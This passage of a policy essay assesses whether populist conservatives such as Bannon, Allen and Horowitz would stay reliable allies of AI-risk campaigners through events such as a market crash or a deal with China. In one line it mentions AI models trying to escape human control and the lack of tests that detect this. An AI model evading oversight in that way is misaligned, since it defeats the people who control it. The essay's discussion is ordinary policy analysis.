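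He came closer on China, mostly because of a scandal. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, admitted to an affair with a woman American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Licensing records then showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Lawmakers from both parties tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions.

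### Trump, Fox News and the election

Bannon broke with Trump's policy but avoided blaming Trump for it. The day before the Washington event, Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) reported that he held the technology companies responsible for the president's unwillingness to regulate. He later explained the unpopular war with Iran in a similar way, saying that lobbyists had influenced Trump, according to RadarOnline's *Trump Ally Steve Bannon Claims MAGA Will Make Comeback* (2026). The companies do lobby Trump, so this may be partly true, but it is also a convenient explanation for Bannon if he wants to oppose Trump's policies and remain his friend.

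Bannon's friendship with Trump survived. In an interview recorded on 29 September for CBS News' *Steve Bannon on the GOP and the midterms*, Bannon ranked Trump with Washington and Lincoln and claimed to be leading the effort to get him to run for a third term. He also argued for voting Republican, saying a Democratic House would tie Trump up in subpoenas for two years.

That was also a choice about AI, whether or not he saw it that way. The Republican speaker opposed a moratorium and wanted the companies to police themselves, while Democrats were more likely to regulate. Bannon also cares about immigration and trade, and may care about them more, so he wasn't being a hypocrite. But his conduct suggests he ranks AI regulation below keeping Republicans in power, which is surprising in someone who calls AI the most important thing in human history.

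On the day of that interview, *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026) named Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain as Fox hosts who were pushing back. Data centres had become an issue in the midterms. Fox News is a serious opponent for the populists because it reaches far more Republicans than Tucker Carlson's network does. The hosts may not have changed any commentator's mind, but they could reduce the number of Republicans who agree with the populists.

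Allen seems to have been less affected by these pressures. In March 2026, he appeared on Bannon's War Room's *Episode 5206* (2026) to discuss Humans First, a political movement co-founded by the conservative organiser Amy Kremer, and the use of AI in the war with Iran. According to a machine summary of the broadcast, he warned that in many cases the decision to kill now began with AI and a human then checked it. On 9 September, he called AI agents "immigrants" in a speech in Dallas, minutes before Trump went on stage across town. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, took part in the same event as Allen, and Smith judged that AI had lost the debate.

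### From October to December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Days earlier, HR NEWS had written that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Both could be right, because a voter can take data centres seriously and still care more about petrol prices. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about superintelligence.

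At a Reuters conference on 1 December, Bannon blamed the Republicans' loss on the war and on the failure to deliver on mass deportations and H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Reveals Messy Stephen Miller Prediction*. He thought that only the promises on tariffs and the economy had been kept. He could easily have blamed the party for siding with the tech companies too, but AI isn't among the reasons The Daily Beast quotes. Two weeks earlier, he had praised Trump's new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, for his commitment to the movement's agenda, listing items from deportations to economic nationalism but not AI. This is only weak evidence that he has lost interest in AI, since his interviewers were asking about the election and he broadcasts for hours every day.

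Carlson broke with the Republican Party, but not over AI. He announced in June that he would no longer support its candidates, and RadarOnline's *'Strap In'* (2026) attributes the decision to foreign policy.

The administration has meanwhile offered conservatives a different complaint about AI. Vice-President JD Vance said in a speech after the midterms that nearly all the creators of powerful models were secular progressives who would build their worldview into every answer. He asked Congress to protect free speech, as The New Republic reported in a hostile column. A populist angry at the AI companies could take up this cause without quarrelling with Trump or asking anyone to slow down. If Bannon and Allen start to talk mainly about biased chatbots, that would suggest the pressure had worked.

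None of the commentators clearly reversed his position between October and early December 2026. Politicians changed their positions more than the commentators did. Trahan rewrote her bill, and some Republicans in Congress joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, according to the Associated Press. But Sanders, who had promised a ban in September, was still calling for one in December and wanted to treat AI as a national emergency.

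The table leaves several verdicts open because two months is too short to show whether someone has held to a demand, especially with an election in the middle. January will be a harder test, because Bannon will have to decide whether to urge Republicans in the new Congress to vote for Democratic bills.

| Commentator | Demand | Main justification | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Let states keep their AI laws | Pre-emption is a favour to big technology companies | Yes, through December 2025, even against Trump. His position on the 2026 bills is unclear |
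| Steve Bannon | Prohibit superintelligence | Danger claim | Doubtful. He signed the call in October 2025, but by September 2026 he wanted regulation without a halt |
| Steve Bannon | Executive action and a permanent regulator | Distrust of the companies, and the danger claim | Too early to judge |
| Steve Bannon | Cut China off from American AI | National rivalry | Too early to judge |
| Joe Allen | Prohibit superintelligence | Danger claim | His alarm lasted from October 2025 to at least September 2026. It is unclear whether he still wants a full ban |
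| Glenn Beck | Prohibit superintelligence | Danger claim | Too little evidence, though he still compared AI to a nuclear weapon in the second half of 2026 |
| Daniel Horowitz | No bailout of AI companies | Valuation claim | Yes, for a year, but no actual rescue has tested it |

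## How far can campaigners on catastrophic risk rely on them?

Campaigners on catastrophic risk will need Republican votes in the new Congress. Even if all 56 senators on the Democratic side backed an AI bill, they would be four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a presidential veto. Steve Bannon and Joe Allen speak to voters who might push Republican senators to supply the missing votes, but campaigners can plan on that help only if it will last.

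An ally is reliable on a policy if they would still support it after one of their reasons turned out to be false or became irrelevant. This has little to do with sincerity. Someone who wants to restrict data centres only because they fear a crash may be sincere and still lose interest once the crash has happened.

Suppose each of an ally's reasons for supporting a policy has a 30% chance of failing within two years. If he has one reason, campaigners have a 30% chance of losing him. If he has two independent reasons and either is enough, the chance falls to 9%. But if he needs both, it rises to 51%. For example, he might accept a ban on superintelligence only if he thinks both that superintelligence is dangerous and that the ban won't help China. Extra reasons help only if each can support the policy alone, and they help less if the same event could undermine several at once.

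### Agreement without shared reasons

People who want the same law for different reasons can still pass it. The law professor Cass Sunstein named this kind of cooperation in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). In his account, people in a legal dispute agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, but not on fundamental principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular.

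Three judges can agree that a city can't fine a man for a rude sign on his lawn, even if their reasons differ. One may believe that free speech helps people find the truth, another that adults should say what they like, and the third may just think the case resembles an earlier one. They can write the ruling without settling what free speech is for. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein argues that this kind of agreement also plays a large part in democratic discussion.

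Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with researchers who worry about much more powerful future systems. They think this kind of agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The resulting rules can also last longer, because they need not assume that AI will advance and don't become obsolete if it does. A rule that outsiders must test new models, for instance, is useful whether or not superintelligence is possible.

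They also cite a group of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The scientists kept to concrete policy goals they agreed on and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and may have lost a chance to influence policy. These cases illustrate the argument but don't prove it, since a treaty between superpowers has many causes. The missile-defence scientists also had more in common with one another than a safety researcher has with Bannon.

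More importantly, a political ally can withdraw a month later, which a judge who has joined a ruling can't do. Agreement without shared reasons therefore works best for a single decision, such as the Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a compromise that would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five, with some exemptions. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that it collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI, told Woolf he couldn't remember the technology industry suffering a similar defeat. The senators didn't have to agree on why they were voting. Regulators and treaties need longer-lasting support, because a regulator needs money from Congress every year and a treaty has to outlast several presidents.

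### Where such alliances break

The simplest problem is that the allies may have agreed on very little. Stix and Maas warn against agreements on vague principles, which hide disagreements without producing policy. In April 2026, Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said that Bannon, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He was talking about a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge", a principle that almost anyone could endorse, including most heads of AI companies.

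*AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that by September, Sanders wanted Congress to act and Bannon wanted Trump to issue an order. This disagreement is fairly small, since an order could come before a bill, but it would matter more if the two required different things.

Events can also change what the allies want. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks it is risky to give populists power on the basis of their "current, incidental commitments". In *The Devil You Know*, published in October 2025, he points out that a senator loses little by proposing a strict safety bill that won't pass. He might behave differently if responsible for economic growth. Leicht preferred a deal with the tech right, which at least understood the technology. But two months later Trump signed his order against state AI laws, so it is unclear how much the tech right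 would have conceded.

Rachel Bovard, a populist conservative policy advocate, told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that "coalitions are only means, not ends", in a passage that Blaze Media quotes. She also said that conservatives must be "Machiavellian in our coalition building". She was thinking of Silicon Valley donors and of the decades in which, as she sees it, libertarians ran the conservative movement, but the principle would apply equally to safety campaigners. They can hardly complain, because the coalition is only a means for them too. They can also tell from her statement that she would leave the alliance when it stopped serving her values.

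Populists could also drop these allies and lose little. Leicht notes that there are "no AI safety senators", and thinks this is partly why David Sacks attacked safety advocates more than he attacked Republicans who worried about jobs. Many safety advocates come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Jon Stokes calls it "cultlike" in the same Blaze Media article that quotes Bovard.

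### What safety advocates say about the alliance

Advocates disagree about whether any of this should deter them. The post *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that the populist movement is happening anyway and that a broad coalition has to be uncomfortable. It cites the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. But Navalny never removed Putin, and in 2021 Amnesty International temporarily stopped calling him a prisoner of conscience because of xenophobic statements from his nationalist years.

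The psychologist Geoffrey Miller tried to persuade conservatives by appealing to their own values. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he reports good questions, a lot of interest from conservative media and an interview with Allen. That is his own impression, and interest isn't a commitment to a policy. Under another of his posts, *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, a commenter worried that if conservatives attacked AI as a liberal project, liberals might support it. Miller answered that advocates should keep the issue nonpartisan by finding arguments that appeal to people with different values. For conservatives, he stressed the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage.

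This could work, but an advocate who talks to conservatives about marriage and to progressives about inequality may look like an opportunist to both. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* also recommends giving each side its own reason to care, but says advocates should keep quiet about their unrelated political opinions. *The current AI strategic landscape* takes a middle position. Its left-wing author wants the movement to engage everyone, but is not interested in pretending to be conservative.

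Leicht argues against building a mass movement at all in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He says most people who want AI regulated have reasons other than loss of control, so a mass movement would have to rely on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that he expects such a movement to be "captured" and to end up with misguided proposals.

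Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It followed a violent attack that safety groups, including PauseAI, condemned but some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated. It suggests that the safety community raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. If so, avoiding angry people wouldn't make them less angry. But the celebrations also support Leicht's fear that advocates can't control the people they recruit.

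Nobody seems to have measured how much credibility campaigners lose by appearing with Bannon. To measure it cheaply, researchers could survey Democratic voters about a proposal for testing AI models, tell half of them that Bannon supports it, and compare the two groups' support.

### Six policies and four reasons

An ally can be reliable on one policy but useless on another. The table marks whether each reason supports a policy, has no bearing on it or counts against it. The marks are judgements about what each reason implies by itself.

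| Policy | Valuation claim | Danger claim | Distrust of elites | Hostility to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bailouts | Supports | Supports | Supports | Opposes |
| Independent testing | Leaves alone | Supports | Supports | Leaves alone |
| Company liability | Leaves alone | Supports | Supports | Leaves alone |
| Limits on data centres | Supports | Supports | Supports | Opposes |
| Ban on superintelligence | Leaves alone | Supports | Leaves alone | Opposes |
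| Agreement with China | Leaves alone | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |

The claim that AI is dangerous is a reason to oppose bailouts, because cheap loans would pay for more dangerous research. It supports legal liability only up to a point. Nobody could sue after human extinction, but the threat of lawsuits may prevent smaller disasters. People hostile to China can consistently support testing if the tests take weeks, but not if they take years.

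Distrust of elites doesn't by itself justify a ban on superintelligence. Someone who merely distrusts Sam Altman might be content for someone else to build it, or might think supporters of a ban take his sales pitch too seriously. The same distrust counts against an agreement with China, because officials and experts would write and monitor it.

The danger claim supports all six policies, so campaigners can work with almost any ally on at least one of them. Daniel Horowitz argues from the valuation claim and distrust of elites, so he should be reliable on bailouts and fairly reliable on data centres. Limits on data centres also attract people on the left, for different reasons. Scherer thinks Sanders saw a possible "alliance of convenience" with Eliezer Yudkowsky partly because both want a moratorium on building data centres.

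But only the danger claim supports the ban and the agreement with China, the two policies that would do most to prevent a dangerous superintelligence. Bannon accepts all four reasons, so some of his own beliefs weaken his case for these policies.

The table leaves out religious objections, which may be more durable than any of its four reasons. Allen told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the real issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos". A religious objection supports a ban even if superintelligence would be perfectly safe, and no change in share prices could refute it. It gives less support to safety testing, because passing the tests would not answer the objection.

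### Four events

#### A market crash

A crash would make opposition to bailouts more urgent and would probably increase distrust of the companies, so support for testing and liability should survive. Limits on data centres would lose some support because fewer companies would be building any.

The ban is harder to predict. AI shares can be overpriced even if AI is dangerous, so a crash shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that a crash is 70% likely if it is real and 80% likely if it isn't. After a crash, he should lower his estimate of the danger only from 10% to about 9%.

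Many people would lower it much further. The investor Roger McNamee, who opposes the AI companies, told Woolf that they began to talk about the probability of doom because they had to seem revolutionary to raise trillions of dollars. He sees no way for statistics on stored data to become an existential risk, except through mass unemployment and a revolution. If AI shares collapsed, an ally who thought like this would conclude that the danger had been part of the fraud.

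The dot-com crash offers a little evidence about what politicians do after a technology bubble bursts. In May 2000, two months after the Nasdaq peaked, the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a law on online privacy. By October 2001, its new chairman, Timothy Muris, had dropped the request. Congress did act on the financial scandals, and in July 2002 the Senate passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounting by 99 votes to none. So politicians responded to the financial complaints and put off the one about privacy. But George W. Bush had since become president, and the attacks of 11 September had changed Congress's priorities, so the crash may have had little to do with the decision to drop the privacy law.

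Prohibition is a closer parallel, because people supported the ban for different reasons. Evangelical churches thought drinking was sinful, industrialists wanted sober workers, and during the First World War many Americans resented the German-American brewers. That resentment faded after the war. After the crash of 1929, the government badly needed the tax revenue from alcohol, and voters wanted the jobs. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had given money to the cause, came out for repeal in 1932, and the ban ended the next year. Many churches still opposed alcohol. The economy wasn't Rockefeller's only reason, since he also complained that Prohibition had encouraged crime. But the history suggests that Allen would be a more dependable ally after a crash than someone who mainly cares about the economy.

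The market fall since October 2026 has tested this only slightly. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari still called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But she isn't a populist conservative, and the fall has not yet become a full crash.

A crash could also divide the allies over a bailout. If OpenAI needed a federal loan, campaigners might want Washington to grant it on the condition that OpenAI give outside testers permanent access to its models. Horowitz would want Washington to refuse the loan.

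#### A marked advance in capability

An impressive new system would strengthen the claim that AI is dangerous and weaken the claim that it is overvalued, since a more capable system may also earn more. Bannon and Allen would become more alarmed, but an ally who objected only that AI would never be profitable would have no objection left.

Something like this happened on a small scale in November. After a mathematician at Anthropic said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams noted that the proof remained unverified, but Ansari and Sanders responded by demanding action.

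An advance in AI might not help campaigners with everybody, because it would also raise the value of winning a race with China. If a Chinese company made the advance, an ally who feared both superintelligence and Beijing might decide that the United States had to catch up before it could safely accept a ban.

#### A change of line by Republican leaders

The table has no column for party loyalty, which could outweigh all four reasons. Allen seems to recognise this. He told Woolf that people look to politicians for signals about what to think, and that Trump was signalling that the tech leaders were "the good guys".

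Trump has since made the signal much stronger. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that in September he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and that he has described people who refuse to use the term as "THE ENEMY!" On 6 November, RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that he supported states that wanted to get rich from it. This is a practical problem for campaigners who want to ban superintelligence, because voters who have adopted Trump's vocabulary will think the proposal is to ban all AI. Campaigners may need to describe what they want to ban without using the word.

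Some evidence suggests that the populists can resist their leaders. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, Steinhauser and Amy Kremer, signed a letter asking him to vet AI systems before release. By then, even officials who favoured testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models. The letter is better evidence than a declaration about human dignity would be, because it asked for something specific that the White House didn't want. It is weaker evidence than support for a Democrat's bill would be, because signing a joint letter is easier.

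Republican leaders might also become more hostile to AI companies, which could create a different problem for campaigners. If these leaders demanded tests for left-wing bias, Bannon could go on supporting "independent testing" while campaigners still had no test that would detect a model trying to escape human control.

#### A deal with Beijing

Campaigners would gain the most, and might lose the most allies, if the United States and China agreed to stop AI development at the same point and could check on each other. Such a treaty would remove the main objection to a ban. But Bannon told NPR that he wanted to shut down China's AI by cutting it off from American technology, and a treaty would probably require Washington to stop trying. Supporters of a ban who mainly want to beat China would then have reason to oppose the treaty, even though those who fear superintelligence should welcome it.

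Loyalty to Trump might help campaigners here, though it usually doesn't. Richard Nixon, who had built his career on anti-communism, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. Many conservatives would have been more suspicious if a Democrat had signed the same document. Bannon might likewise accept a deal from Trump that he would call treason if it came from Sanders. The treaty lasted 30 years, until George W. Bush withdrew from it, so a deal can survive even if many of the people who accepted it never shared the negotiators' reasons.

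### Questions to ask an ally

Campaigners can ask allies now whether they would stay after these events. The most useful question is about the bubble: "Suppose that OpenAI has gone bankrupt and AI shares have lost 80% of their value. Do you still want outsiders to test the most powerful models, and why?" If an ally answers that the surviving companies could still build something dangerous, his reason doesn't depend on the market. If he talks only about savers and debts, campaigners can work with him on bailouts but will need to look elsewhere for help with testing.

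Campaigners should ask Horowitz the opposite question, whether he would still want limits on data centres if AI companies made enormous profits and paid for their own electricity. He might well say yes, because he also objects to the loss of farmland.

China is the hardest issue for Bannon. Campaigners should ask whether he would support a ban on superintelligence if China accepted the same ban and American inspectors could verify its compliance. If he said no, they would know that his hostility to China outweighs his fear of superintelligence. They should also ask whether he would keep the ban if China refused to join. A yes to this second question would be much stronger evidence that he takes the danger as seriously as he says.

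Allies should have to answer questions about details too. "Do you support independent testing?" is too easy to agree to. It is better to ask whether they support having a named organization test models for specific problems, and whether the government could block a model that failed. Anyone who accepts all of that has agreed to a policy, and campaigners can then ask whether he would say the same about a bill with a Democratic sponsor.

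Answering a hypothetical question commits a commentator to little, and people are bad at predicting what they will do under pressure. Asking in public would help, because an ally who later changed his mind would have to explain himself to his audience. But a refusal to answer wouldn't prove much, since a commentator may not want to discuss hypothetical treaties.

Actions an ally has already taken against his own interests are better evidence of his reliability. By that standard, Bannon has earned some trust on state AI laws, because he opposed Trump's order, but less on a ban, because he has softened his demands.

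Campaigners can cooperate with Bannon on the policies where he is reliable and leave his support out of their vote counts on the others. Leicht points out that they can also benefit without reliable allies. As long as populists and the tech right are fighting, neither can easily write AI policy alone, and outsiders have more room to influence it. Campaigners would get that benefit even if they never appeared with Bannon.
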